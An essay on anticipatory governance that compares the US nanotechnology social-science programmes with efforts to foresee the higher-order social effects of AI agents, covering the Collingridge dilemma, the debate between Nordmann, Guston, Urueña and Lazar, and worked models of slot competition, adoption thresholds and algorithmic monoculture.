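# Anticipating the higher-order social effects of AI agents: what the nanotechnology programmes teach

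## Higher-order effects, the nanotechnology programmes and AI agents

In the 2000s the United States government paid social scientists to consider how nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, might affect society. The technology was young, and the hope was to shape it before its effects became hard to change, an approach the social scientists called anticipatory governance. Two decades later AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, are coming into common use. Their effects on society will depend largely on how many people use them and how everyone else responds. The nanotechnology programmes produced forecasts, scenarios, citizens' panels and laboratory studies, so we can ask which of these methods worked and which could work for AI agents.

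### Direct effects and what follows from them

A first-order effect is what a technology does directly for or to its user. A car, for example, gets its driver to work faster than a tram would. A higher-order effect is a consequence of how people, firms and institutions respond to the first-order effects and to one another. American car registrations rose from about half a million in 1910 to eight million in 1920. Drivers could live farther from their work, so builders put up houses where no tram ran. Shops followed their customers, and in 1922 Kansas City got the first suburban shopping centre designed for motorists. Many towns later required new businesses to provide parking, which pushed buildings farther apart and made walking harder. Nobody could have found these effects by testing a car, and no driver chose them.

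People still disagree about what caused urban sprawl, even with a century to look back on. Glaeser and Kahn (2003), in *Sprawl and Urban Growth*, call it "the inexorable product of car-based living" and deny that government policy or bad planning produced it. Other accounts give more weight to subsidised roads and mortgages. Glaeser and Kahn think sprawl has mostly improved people's lives, and that its main social problem is that some people cannot afford the cars it requires.

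That is a spillover, an effect of one person's use of a technology on people who do not use it, or on other users. Issues in Science and Technology's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* gives another example involving cars, in which would-be cyclists stay off the road for fear of being hit. Spillovers often depend on saturation, the share of people in a market, town or organisation who use a given technology. A household without a car lost little when few of its neighbours drove, but it lost a good deal once many of them drove and the shops had moved.

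Higher-order effects are not always bad or unintended. The National Cancer Institute's thesaurus entry *Technology Assessment* pairs first-order effects with intended ones and higher-order effects with unintended ones, but these categories do not always match. Exhaust fumes are a first-order effect of cars, though nobody intends them. A shopping centre for motorists is a higher-order effect, and its developer intends to profit from other people's cars.

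### The Collingridge dilemma

American towns could have planned for the car cheaply in 1910, but hardly anyone could have predicted its effects. By the time those effects were plain, the roads and houses were already built. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of this problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

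The worry is older than Collingridge's book and had already led to technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects to advise policymakers. Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to get early indications of new technologies' good and bad effects, and over two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies. Congress stopped its funding in 1995, amid a wider drive to shrink government. Critics had complained that the office duplicated other bodies' work and reported too slowly for legislators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

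Emilio Daddario, who chaired the House subcommittee that pressed for such an office, had separated the orders of effect as early as 1967. He wrote that direct effects are easy to spot and that they cause "indirect or derivative effects", which over time come to have many causes besides the technology. He therefore chose to concentrate on short-term consequences that natural science could measure. He considered changes in values and attitudes important, but too slow and too hard to predict to be the main focus. Not everyone in the field accepted that ranking. *Technology Assessment*, a history from IAIA, the international association of impact assessors, reproduces Joe Coates's 1976 definition, which emphasises consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed".

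Technology assessment addresses the knowledge side of the dilemma by trying to learn about effects sooner. Collingridge also worked on the control side. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that still perform tolerably when people have made mistakes, and limiting how entrenched a technology becomes. A system of many small production units, for instance, is easier to change than a few huge plants with their own costly infrastructure. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions in the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about power is easy to overlook, but early knowledge helps only if someone who has it can also steer the technology.

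### Why nanotechnology became the test case

Nanotechnology deals with structures between about one and a hundred nanometres across, a nanometre being a billionth of a metre. Materials at that size can have properties they lack in larger pieces. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of American academic research, expected nanotechnology to have an economic impact of more than $1 trillion by 2015. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told Congress that nanotechnology and related technologies of the 2020s would bring the chance to overcome pollution, poverty, disease and ageing. *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) shows that American federal funding rose alongside these promises, from $116 million in 1997 to $960 million in 2004, and that by 2003 at least 30 countries had national programmes or activities. The American programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI),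 began in 2000.

Alarm grew at the same time. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned that tiny self-copying machines could consume the natural world, a scenario known as "grey goo". Others asked more soberly whether the new materials might be the next asbestos. Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired the federal working group on nanotechnology's environmental and health implications, recalls in The Conversation that campaign groups disputed the industry's assurances of safety and that extremists bombed researchers.

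Officials had in mind the recent conflict over genetically modified crops, in which public hostility had cost the industry profits it was counting on. Nuclear power had suffered the same way earlier. The National Research Council, the advisory arm of the American science academies, warned in 2002 that dismissing concerns about nanotechnology could repeat both failures. Philip Bond, a commerce official, argued "as a business proposition" for finding the legitimate ethical and social issues and dealing with them as soon as possible. So from the start, some of the programmes' backers wanted a technology that served the public better, while others wanted less public resistance.

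The US Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) wrote both motives into law. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years and placed four duties on the federal programme:

- It had to set up research to identify ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns, and spread the results widely.
- Its large interdisciplinary research centres had to include activities that addressed those concerns.
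- "Insofar as possible", it had to integrate research on societal concerns with the technical research itself, and ensure that advances improved the quality of life of all Americans.
- It had to bring in the public through regular discussions, such as citizens' panels and consensus conferences, in which lay people question experts and then write a report.

Fisher and Mahajan read these as a progression from weak to strong. A government can fund many studies without changing any experiments, and critics had long made this complaint about the ethics programme attached to the Human Genome Project. Integration was new, and Fisher and Mahajan knew of no earlier federal programme that had brought social questions into the technical work itself. But the same Act also required officials to accelerate the deployment of nanotechnology, and it did not specify which requirement took priority. A House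 committee had already voted down an amendment that would have reserved at least five per cent of the money for research on societal and ethical implications. Five per cent of the sum finally authorised would have been about $185 million.

In the Act, Congress named the use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns to consider during the technology's development.

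### How the centres were set up

In 2004 the NSF invited proposals for a single Center for Nanotechnology in Society, to which it planned to award about $13 million, but it then split the award. Arizona State University received $6.2 million and the University of California, Santa Barbara, $5 million, both for 2005 to 2010, according to *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010). David Guston directed the Arizona centre, CNS-ASU, which became the main home of anticipatory governance, so he writes about it as an insider.

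Because of its smaller budget, CNS-ASU kept only two of the four themes it had proposed, one on privacy, freedom and security and the other on human enhancement and identity. It dropped the themes on environmental health and safety and on equity and political economy, so it began work with no theme of its own on whether the new materials were poisonous or who would gain and lose from them. Within five years, a recast equity theme replaced the privacy theme, but environmental health and safety did not return in the period that Guston describes. Any judgement of what the centre foresaw must take into account that some of the gaps in its work were due to its budget.

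Four programmes, each defined by its methods, ran across the themes and together made up real-time technology assessment. *Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) had proposed before the centre existed that social scientists should work alongside scientists and engineers from the outset, whereas older assessments had often started once there was a technology to assess. At CNS-ASU, one programme tracked the direction of research through databases of publications and patents. Another surveyed the opinions and values of the public and scientists. A third built scenarios and held public deliberations on them. The fourth used interviews and close observation in laboratories to find out whether any of this changed what researchers thought and did.

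The fourth programme gave the centre a way to check on itself and test its hypothesis. According to the NSF's award abstract, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, the hypothesis was that innovation can be steered towards socially desirable goals if the institutions that produce knowledge become more reflexive. *Toward Anticipatory Governance*, on nanoHUB, explains reflexivity as researchers being more aware of the decisions they make on society's behalf. For the hypothesis to hold, researchers have to become more aware, and their awareness has to alter the technology that reaches the public. Interviews and laboratory visits can test the first condition within a few years. The second takes much longer to test, and other causes also affect the technology, as Daddario had said they would.

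CNS-ASU worked with several other universities, including Wisconsin–Madison, Georgia Tech, North Carolina State and Rutgers. It also partnered with NISE Net, a network of science museums, which attended the center's closing event in May 2016.

### Anticipatory governance and its four parts

Anticipatory governance is a capacity spread through society to manage an emerging technology, using many inputs, while it can still be managed. The definition addresses Collingridge's dilemma, whose early stage is the period when management is still possible. Guston distinguishes anticipating from predicting. He traces the word to the Latin for taking something in beforehand, and compares anticipation to building up a capability. On this view, a society that has rehearsed several futures is better prepared for whatever happens, including a future nobody rehearsed. Critics doubt that rehearsal can prepare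 a society for effects nobody can foresee.

Guston also uses "governance" broadly. He complains that debate over new technologies tends to swing between going ahead with them and banning them. The options in between include licences, liability rules, patents, treaties, technical standards, codes of conduct, education and protest. He counts the laboratory as a place of governance too, because researchers settle a good deal there before any regulator sees their work.

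Three of the approach's four parts are foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means developing several plausible futures to deliberate on, rather than predicting one. CNS-ASU did this by running workshops and writing short scenes of future products. Engagement means structured public deliberation about a technology, and the centre's biggest exercise took place at six sites across the country in 2008. Issues in Science and Technology points out that the old Office of Technology Assessment never developed a way to draw on the informed views of ordinary people. Integration means that social scientists work with the researchers who build a technology while they are building it. The centre coordinated twenty such studies in laboratories on three continents. This aim predates nanotechnology, since in 1945 the physiologist Detlev Bronk urged Congress to let the future NSF fund social science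 so that social and natural scientists could solve problems together as they arose and prevent many others.

The remaining part is doing the three together, which Guston calls "ensemble-ization". Citizens cannot deliberate on a technology that does not yet exist unless somebody gives them scenarios. Scenarios become implausible unless working scientists check them, and social scientists in a laboratory need to know what the public values to contribute more than their own opinions. Because the three depend on one another, the approach needs large, long-lasting grants, and Guston was already warning in 2010 that the NSF programme funding the two centres was due to end.

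He also acknowledges that the centre's job was to show that such methods were possible, and that it had no power to put them into effect. It could organise a national citizens' forum, but it could not say who would run one to influence policy. Maynard, writing in The Conversation, is more confident. He credits wide consultation, much of it under the NNI, with laying the foundation on which nanotechnology could thrive, and he urges AI developers to do the same. But Maynard took part in the work he praises, and a technology can thrive without anyone having foreseen its effects.

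### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with tools on someone's behalf, with little step-by-step direction. A chatbot asked about flights to Lisbon describes the options, while an agent can search the airlines' sites, compare fares, buy the ticket and put the trip in the calendar. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The model picks an action, such as opening a web page or running some code. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next action, until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck. An agent's mistakes and successes affect other people because it uses its tools to send messages, spend money and change files that others rely on.

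By late 2026 agents do ordinary paid work, especially in software, and some companies run them in teams. Their spread is harder to measure than that of cars, which have to be registered. Surveys of whether people use AI count someone who gets a recipe from a chatbot the same as someone who gives an agent a day's work, so their totals are at best an upper limit on the use of agents. National averages can also mislead, because agents might be rare in a country but used by nearly all the firms bidding in one market. Anyone trying to anticipate higher-order effects needs to know the share of firms in that market that use agents.

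Here agents differ most from nanotechnology, on which social scientists tried out anticipatory governance. Researchers could study a nanomaterial's main risks one substance at a time. A toxicologist can expose cells or animals to a measured dose of one kind of particle, vary its size and coating, and record the damage. The number of people who buy sunscreen containing that particle affects how much of it ends up in rivers, but not what a given dose does to a cell.

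Many effects of agents arise from interactions between users, so testing one agent alone can correctly show that it works but will not reveal them. Suppose a diner has an agent that checks a popular restaurant's booking page every few seconds for cancelled tables. The diner gets a table, and other people barely notice. If most diners have such an agent, every cancelled table is taken within seconds, no agent gives its owner an advantage over the others, and people who look for themselves find nothing. To discourage speculative bookings, the restaurant starts charging a deposit, which people who have never used an agent also have to pay.

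Someone assessing a nanomaterial could learn a lot about its dangers from the material itself, whereas someone assessing the booking agent would also have to know how many other diners had one and how the restaurant would respond. The difference is one of degree. A tester can reproduce some of the harm agents do, such as deleting the wrong files, with one agent and one computer, and nanotechnology raised questions about privacy and human enhancement that no toxicologist could answer.

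## The dispute over whether social effects can be foreseen

An assessor can foresee that a restaurant will start charging deposits only by predicting how people will respond to a technology as well as what it can do. During the nanotechnology programmes, philosophers and social scientists argued over whether anyone can do this well enough to justify the effort. Philosophers are now having much the same argument about AI.

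### Nordmann's "if and then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, thought that ethicists were spending too much time on technologies that might never exist. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) traces the problem to a kind of sentence that begins with something that might become possible, such as a direct link between brains and machines, and ends with a consequence that needs attention now, such as the threat to privacy from machines that read minds. By the end of the sentence, the doubt about whether the technology is possible has been dropped, so readers start thinking about privacy law even though no engineer has shown that such a machine can work.

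Nordmann had collected several conditional arguments of this kind. According to one, if molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years, we must reorganise the economy for an age of abundance. According to another, if machines gain more agency, we must change the criminal codes to hold them responsible. According to the most extreme, if research could extend life indefinitely, anyone who objects to it is letting people die. By that reasoning, the research deserves support however unlikely it is to succeed.

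Writers often drop the uncertainty by extending a trend. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed people spell out words on a screen by concentrating. Patients had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and at that rate, according to the minutes, they might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that picking out letters is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend. Other writers shift the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that nobody could safely assume there would be no human-level AI in 2050, so it was important to consider its arrival. Nordmann thought that being unable to rule something out was a poor reason to prepare for it.

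The dispute matters mainly because ethical concern is, as Nordmann puts it, a scarce resource. While ethicists discussed mind-reading, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, which acts on the brain directly and can change a patient's mood as well as relieve tremors. CNS-ASU had made a similar choice when it kept human enhancement as a topic and dropped environmental health and safety.

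Nordmann contrasts all this with global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without assuming any scientific breakthrough. For new technologies he recommends "vision assessment", which means examining a promise as something people are making today. An assessor would ask how credible the promise is and whether the technology would solve a problem that people acknowledge. *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about a meeting near Edinburgh where Nordmann argued his case, lists some of the checks he wanted. Historians and statisticians would examine Ray Kurzweil's thesis of exponential growth, and a scientific academy would report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. He did not object to thought experiments, provided nobody mistook them for forecasts.

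Two years later Nordmann repeated the complaint with Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology policy, in *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009). In 2003 three Toronto researchers had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. By 2009, Nordmann and Rip wrote, the field had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, but most of this work was too futuristic. They also noted that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate, because a philosopher worrying about a product makes it sound more real and so helps its promoters.

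Nordmann and Rip wanted people to hold promoters to account for their promises, and to discuss particular nanotechnologies, such as antibacterial surfaces, rather than "nanotechnology" in general. One topic they considered neglected was the remote monitoring of patients, which they expected to change how patients, doctors and hospitals deal with one another. That would be a higher-order effect, so they thought some social consequences were worth working out in advance, but they wanted the work to start from devices that existed or nearly did.

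Their evidence that attention was misdirected is thin, though. They counted publications on nanoethics but not how many were speculative. They also didn't show that the people writing about mind-reading would otherwise have studied remote monitoring, which might not have interested them.

### Roache, Grunwald and Guston reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the focus on speculation was a distraction. In her view, ethicists should work on whatever does the most good, and an unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, twice that of a danger certain to kill 500. Roache also thought that a ban on speculative topics would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics.

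The arithmetic is sound, but it needs a probability, and nobody had one for mind-reading machines. It also needs an estimate of how much today's thinking would reduce the harm. For a remote technology, the reduction could be close to zero, because nobody knows yet what to change. The editors of one nanoethics collection had argued that raising irrelevant concerns does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this leaves out what else the people raising those concerns could have done with their time.

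Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, took the complaint seriously and proposed renaming the work "explorative philosophy of nanotechnology". In *Explorative Nanophilosophy*, he argues that ethical judgements about new technology always depend on assumptions about the future, so somebody has to examine how well supported those assumptions are. Such exploration can be useful even if the technology never arrives. For instance, philosophers can work out where healing ends and enhancement begins without assuming that any particular implant will exist. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which draws mainly on computing, adds that speculation lets people raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask.

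Guston answered with his distinction between preparing for the future and predicting it. He also directed the charge of neglect at ethicists who attend only to the present, comparing them to ostriches and saying they may help to perpetuate present injustices. *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025) applies the same distinction to AI and sets out five decisions that developers should make when planning how to anticipate harms.

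Guston's position is hard to refute, which is also a weakness. If a foresight exercise makes no predictions, nobody can fault it when the futures it describes do not happen. It needs another test, such as whether participants respond faster or better to a surprise than similar people who did not take part.

### Nordmann on anticipatory governance

After attacking speculative ethics in his first paper, Nordmann turned to anticipatory governance itself. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he agrees that it is good to be prepared but denies that this requires knowledge of the future, however tentative. He gives the example of physics students who had to run across a basketball court and drop a ball so that it landed on a marked spot. They knew the law of inertia, but many let go just above the spot and the ball carried on past it. Basketball players do better and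 hardly need to know the law.

Nordmann points out that much preparation concerns accidents in the world as it is. Pilots practise for engine failure, and firefighters for a plane hitting a nuclear power plant, because versions of these things have happened before. He calls this the future in a trivial sense, a later moment in a world we already know. But people in a world transformed by new technology will have absorbed that technology into their lives and values, so he argues that judging their world by today's values is paternalistic. He thinks it is incoherent to try to anticipate such a world, and that trying encourages a dangerous illusion that someone can control history. He considers the hope of solving the Collingridge dilemma part of that illusion.

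His example of what futurism misses is fracking, the extraction of gas and oil by fracturing rock. Fracking was an old idea, but it surprised policymakers and technology assessors because they were looking for the future energy mix in the latest research.

The history of the car suggests that higher-order effects fall on both sides of Nordmann's line. In 1910 a planner who had watched builders put up houses along tramlines could have guessed from that precedent alone that they would do the same along good roads. The planner would have found it much harder to guess that towns would one day require shops to provide parking, or that millions of people would come to prefer living where they had to drive.

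Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, answers that Nordmann has attacked only one kind of anticipation. Urueña distinguishes four, which a restaurant owners' association could apply to booking agents like this:

- **Predictive:** forecast the share of tables that agents will book in 2030.
- **Strategic:** decide that half of all tables should stay open to people who book for themselves, and work out the steps that would get there.
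- **Exploratory:** write several futures, including one where restaurants ban agents and one where they sell tables only through them, and have owners, diners and programmers argue about them.
- **Critical-hermeneutic,** meaning the interpretation of other people's visions: ask who is promising that agents will make dining fairer, what they assume about diners and what they have to sell.

Urueña then considers whether these kinds of exercise are open to three of Nordmann's complaints, namely that people come to treat an imagined future as fact, that it distracts them from the present, and that it makes them feel in control. Predictive exercises are open to all three, but the founders of anticipatory governance had already rejected prediction. Strategic exercises are at some risk because they fix on a target. Exploratory exercises are at less risk because it is harder to believe in one future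 when considering several. Critical exercises are the least vulnerable, and Nordmann had recommended them in 2007 as "vision assessment".

The dispute was therefore partly about the meaning of "anticipation", because Urueña includes in it some of the things that Nordmann wanted to replace it with. They still disagree about whether imagining possible futures helps people govern a technology. Urueña's test is theoretical, and he acknowledges that organisers have often monitored poorly what participants learn. Exploratory exercises also rely on some of the knowledge that Nordmann distrusts, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to discuss.

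### Lazar's technological horizon

In 2025 the philosopher Seth Lazar defended trying to anticipate AI's social effects, while accepting that much anticipation had been bad. He considers its most serious fault to be technological determinism, the belief that a technology's properties determine how society will use it. Early writers about the internet saw that it could trap people in echo chambers and concluded that it would, but its effects turned out to be much more complicated. When capable language models appeared, some people expected fake content to destroy democratic institutions by itself. Such forecasts leave out how users, firms and governments respond.

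Lazar's remedy is to stay within what he calls the technological horizon, the set of possible worlds that we can understand reasonably well from current knowledge of AI systems and of present social, political and economic structures. An assessor may imagine a plausible extension of today's agents, but not an arbitrary machine in an arbitrary society.

Within the horizon, Lazar looks for hazards and opportunities rather than predicting how things will turn out overall. These are features of a system that make some outcome more or less likely in a given setting. For example, he expects agents to strengthen the large technology platforms because agents will enter an economy that those platforms already dominate. He presents this as one pressure that others could outweigh and that designers or regulators could try to reduce.

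He thinks this work is especially worthwhile under four conditions:

1. The technology is progressing rapidly.
2. Little time may pass between a discovery and its use across society.
3. The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
4. People have some means of influencing the outcome in advance.

Lazar considers the first and third plainly true of AI. He admits that the second is contentious, because businesses can take years to adopt new tools, but argues that a software company can send a new model to millions of customers in an update. On the fourth, he contrasts AI with nanotechnology. He thinks ethicists could do little to shape the outcome of nanotechnology, whereas the developers of an AI agent can design how it behaves.

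This last condition holds only partly for higher-order effects. The developer of a popular booking agent could limit how often it checks for cancelled tables, and that one change would affect every customer at once. Nobody had this kind of influence over nanomaterials in general. But the developer cannot decide how many diners use rival agents or whether restaurants charge deposits, and a developer who sets such a limit alone may lose customers to one who doesn't.

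Lazar rejects Nordmann's argument from scarce attention. He says that whether concern for one issue reduces concern for another is an empirical question, and that future harms may turn out to be more serious. His objection puts some of the burden of proof back on Nordmann, who asserted that attention was scarce without measuring where it went, but it doesn't show that attention is plentiful.

### Warnings that prevent what they foretell

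Lazar's main example of successful anticipation is algorithmic discrimination. Researchers warned that software trained on past decisions would repeat the prejudices in those decisions. They demonstrated the biases, proposed ways to reduce them and argued against using systems that nobody could repair. Lazar writes that the harm so far has been less severe than a reader of that literature might reasonably have feared, and he credits the warnings for this.

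Lazar may be right, but the harm would also have failed to appear if the warning had been a false alarm. Companies might have corrected the systems anyway, because biased predictions are often bad for business, or adopted them more slowly than expected. The harm may also have happened unnoticed, since applicants rejected by a program seldom learn how it treated other people. Lazar offers no comparison that would help distinguish between these explanations.

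To show that the warnings worked, someone would need to know what happened where nobody gave them. An auditor could test similar products from twenty companies, publish the results for ten chosen at random, and test all twenty again a year later. If the ten named companies improved much more than the others, publicity probably caused the difference. Company records would also help, particularly if they showed managers cancelling or changing a product because of a specific study. Both kinds of evidence would need to be combined with a measure of what happened to the people affected, because a product can improve on the auditor's test and still treat applicants unfairly.

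Forecasts can also help to bring about what they predict. The computer industry used Moore's Law, the prediction of steady exponential growth in computing power, as a plan, which is why Nordmann calls it self-fulfilling. Counting which predictions came true is therefore an unreliable way to judge foresight, because a useful warning counts as a failure if people heed it and prevent the harm, and a forecast counts as a success even if it came true because its readers acted on it.

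### Agents already in use

In 2007 Nordmann listed growing machine agency among the premises that people were treating as fact too early. Machines now plan and carry out paid work, so some of his objections no longer hold for AI agents, and Bostrom's advice to consider intelligent machines before 2050 looks better than Nordmann's dismissal of it. Conclusions drawn from that premise still need their own argument, however. The existence of capable agents does not mean that criminal codes should hold machines responsible, since a legislature could hold the companies that make them or the people who use them responsible instead.

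The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* contrasts nanoethics with bioethics, which began in earnest in the 1960s and dealt with medical practices and biotechnologies that had long existed. People who study AI agents are now closer to the position of the early bioethicists, because they can watch what agents do, and buyers can test developers' promises. They also have less need to choose between studying the present and the future, because a study of how restaurants treat booking agents this year provides material for both.

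Assessors can still misjudge the social effects of AI agents. An assessor absorbed in fully automated companies might overlook ordinary agents that flood a town council with planning objections, much as energy experts overlooked fracking. Sellers will respond to agents that can compare every price on the internet, and they might move their charges into fees that agents don't check, or use their own agents to follow one another's prices upwards. Determinism is still tempting, and an assessor who gives in to it would overlook these responses and expect prices to fall.

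The objection about institutions and values remains the strongest once the technology has arrived. Lazar's horizon depends on holding society roughly constant, and he suspects that even AI able to transform every sector lies within it, partly because large-scale social structures are comparatively stable. That assumption may be good enough for predicting a first response, such as the restaurant's deposit. After that, diners without spare cash might stop booking, a company might start selling tables reserved for verified humans, and the city might regulate deposits. Each response changes the conditions for the next. An assessor with an independent 70 per cent chance of predicting each step correctly has about a 24 per cent chance of getting four in a row right. Lazar accepts that if AI is going to affect everything, holding the rest of the world constant becomes the riskier assumption.

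People will change as well. Someone who grows up with agents may think it rude to phone a restaurant and take up a waiter's time. People today can say they would dislike such a world, but they have no special authority over those who will live in it.

An assessor who waits has fewer steps to predict. Once restaurants charge deposits, the assessor can observe real diners and has to predict only the next response. But waiting creates a small-scale version of Collingridge's dilemma, because by then the restaurants have rewritten their booking systems and grown used to the income, which makes the deposits harder to reverse.

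## Why some effects appear only when many people use agents

To predict how restaurants or courts will respond to agents, an assessor needs to know how the effects change as more people use agents. Four mechanisms can produce effects that a test with one user would miss: competition for a fixed supply, thresholds in adoption, agents that make the same choice because they share a model, and institutions that change their rules in response. All four can operate even if every agent does what its owner wants.

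### Competition for a fixed supply

Suppose a driving test centre has 100 slots and 400 applicants, so each applicant has a 25% chance of getting one. Some applicants then get agents that always book before a human can. If 5% have them, those 20 people all get slots and the other 380 compete for the remaining 80, which cuts their chance to about 21%. At 25% adoption, agent users take every slot, and any further users can only take slots from other users.

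| Share using agents | A user's chance | A non-user's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 25% |
| 5% | 100% | 21% |
| 25% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 100% | 25% | – |

Once every applicant uses an agent, everyone is back at 25%, but they are now paying for agents and the centre has far more requests to handle. If each person used to check the website twice a day and each agent checks it once a minute, daily requests rise from 800 to 576,000.

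For S slots, N applicants and an adopting share a, the number of users is aN, and the chances are:

- **If aN is at most S:** a user's chance is 1, and a non-user's is (S − aN) / (N − aN).
- **If aN is at least S:** a user's chance is S / (aN), and a non-user's is 0.

The two cases meet at aN = S, where the adopting share equals S/N, each applicant's chance before agents arrived. When slots are scarcer, non-users are therefore shut out at a lower level of adoption. With 20 applicants for every slot, 5% adoption is enough to leave non-users with no slots. The average chance across all applicants stays at S/N at any level of adoption, because booking faster does not create slots.

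Suppose a researcher gives agents to 20 applicants chosen at random. All 20 get slots, compared with 21% of the others, so the researcher correctly reports an advantage of 79 percentage points. About 75 of those points are the users' gain over their original 25%, and the other four are the loss that the agents caused to the comparison group. That loss is easy to miss because it is spread over 380 people. A reader might wrongly conclude that the centre should give everyone an agent, but with only 100 slots, 300 of the 400 applicants would still miss out. A larger random sample of users would not remove the problem, because the benefit depends on most people not having an agent.

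Applicants still have a reason to keep their agents after the benefit has gone. When everyone uses an agent, anyone who gives theirs up sees their chance of success fall from 25% to zero. All 400 might prefer that nobody used agents, but none can gain by stopping first.

Real agents may also benefit the group as a whole. If ten of the 100 slots used to go empty after late cancellations, agents that filled them would raise everyone's chance of getting a slot from 22.5% to 25%. This gain would last, but it would be much smaller than the one the pilot found. Advantages in other markets may shrink without vanishing. In a model of financial trading, *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) finds that the benefit of a larger neural network falls by 44% as a group of traders goes from none using it to all using it.

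Crowding can also reduce the supply itself. Too many cars on a road slow everyone down, whereas applicants who miss a test slot do not make the test worse for those who get one. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes a case similar to the road, in which agents draw on a battery that can serve only a fixed number of them at once. If more agents than that draw power, the system overloads.

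British learner drivers have already faced a version of the slot problem. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) found an average wait of 22 weeks in September 2025, and reported that learners might pay third parties up to £500 for a test that normally cost £62 on a weekday. The wait had been just over five weeks in early 2020, according to the National Audit Office's *Watchdog urges DVSA to address driving test delay backlog*. The auditors pointed to a shortage of examiners and said third parties were booking many of the slots, often with bots.

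*End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026), from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the tests, quotes the agency's head as saying that bots and third parties raised the price for some learners and made tests unavailable to many others. A simple program can watch a booking page, so these bots need not be AI agents. Agents could let people use the same tactic even if they cannot write such a program or pay a tout.

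### Thresholds in adoption

Some effects start suddenly when adoption passes a threshold. Suppose a clinic takes 200 bookings a day and keeps its phone line open as long as at least 50 of them come by phone. At 70% adoption of booking agents, 60 patients still phone, so the line stays open. At 76%, only 48 do, so the clinic closes the line, and those 48 must get an agent or go in person. Researchers who studied the clinic at 10%, 40% and 70% adoption would have found no harm to people who phone, and no sign in their data that the line would close.

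Closing the line also pushes the remaining patients towards agents, so adoption may jump from 76% to nearly 100%. If some patients later give up their agents, the clinic may not rehire its receptionist.

Thresholds also arise when a technology becomes more useful to each user as others join. A plumber gains little by publishing a calendar that agents can read if few customers have agents, and customers gain little from agents if they can book few plumbers. *Building a Sovereign Benchmark* (2026) models how institutions make a similar choice about joining a shared benchmark. In the model, adoption sustains itself once a critical mass of institutions has joined, so a government can stop subsidising it before it reaches its final level. By the same logic, a company that gave agents away for a year could change how a town books its plumbers for much longer than a year.

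More users can also make a technology worse. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a theoretical model, the quality of AI-assisted work may improve at low adoption and then decline past a critical share of users, as errors multiply and people become less able to check them. Each person still has reason to delegate after overall quality starts to fall. These models explain why a threshold might exist, but finding it in a particular market would require measurement. The clinic's manager may know the figure of 50 callers, but nobody counts the people in a profession who can still spot an agent's mistakes.

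### Many agents making the same choice

After a storm, 300 households ask their agents to find a roofer. The agents run on the same model and read the same reviews, so they all choose the highest-rated firm, which can take on only 20 jobs. Most of the households wait for months while other good roofers have little work. Unlike the test centre, which has too few slots, the town has enough roofers, and each recommendation would have been sensible by itself. If the households had asked their neighbours instead, they would probably have chosen a wider range of firms.

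Laboratory experiments have produced this kind of crowding. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found that a shared warning could send nearly all the agents running on one model down the same road. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes agents crowding onto a service that had just recovered. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models' choices were substantially more alike than people's when neither had an incentive to match.

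Researchers call the use of one algorithm across a whole field "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, they can be worse off overall even if it is better than every alternative available to each of them. Sharing an algorithm makes their errors coincide. Suppose three employers' screening programs each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten. If the errors are independent, all three reject the same good applicant one time in a thousand. If the employers share one program with the same error rate, this happens one time in ten.

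Using several models helps less than this arithmetic suggests, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company shared more errors, as did larger models. Buying agents from different suppliers therefore does not guarantee that they will choose independently.

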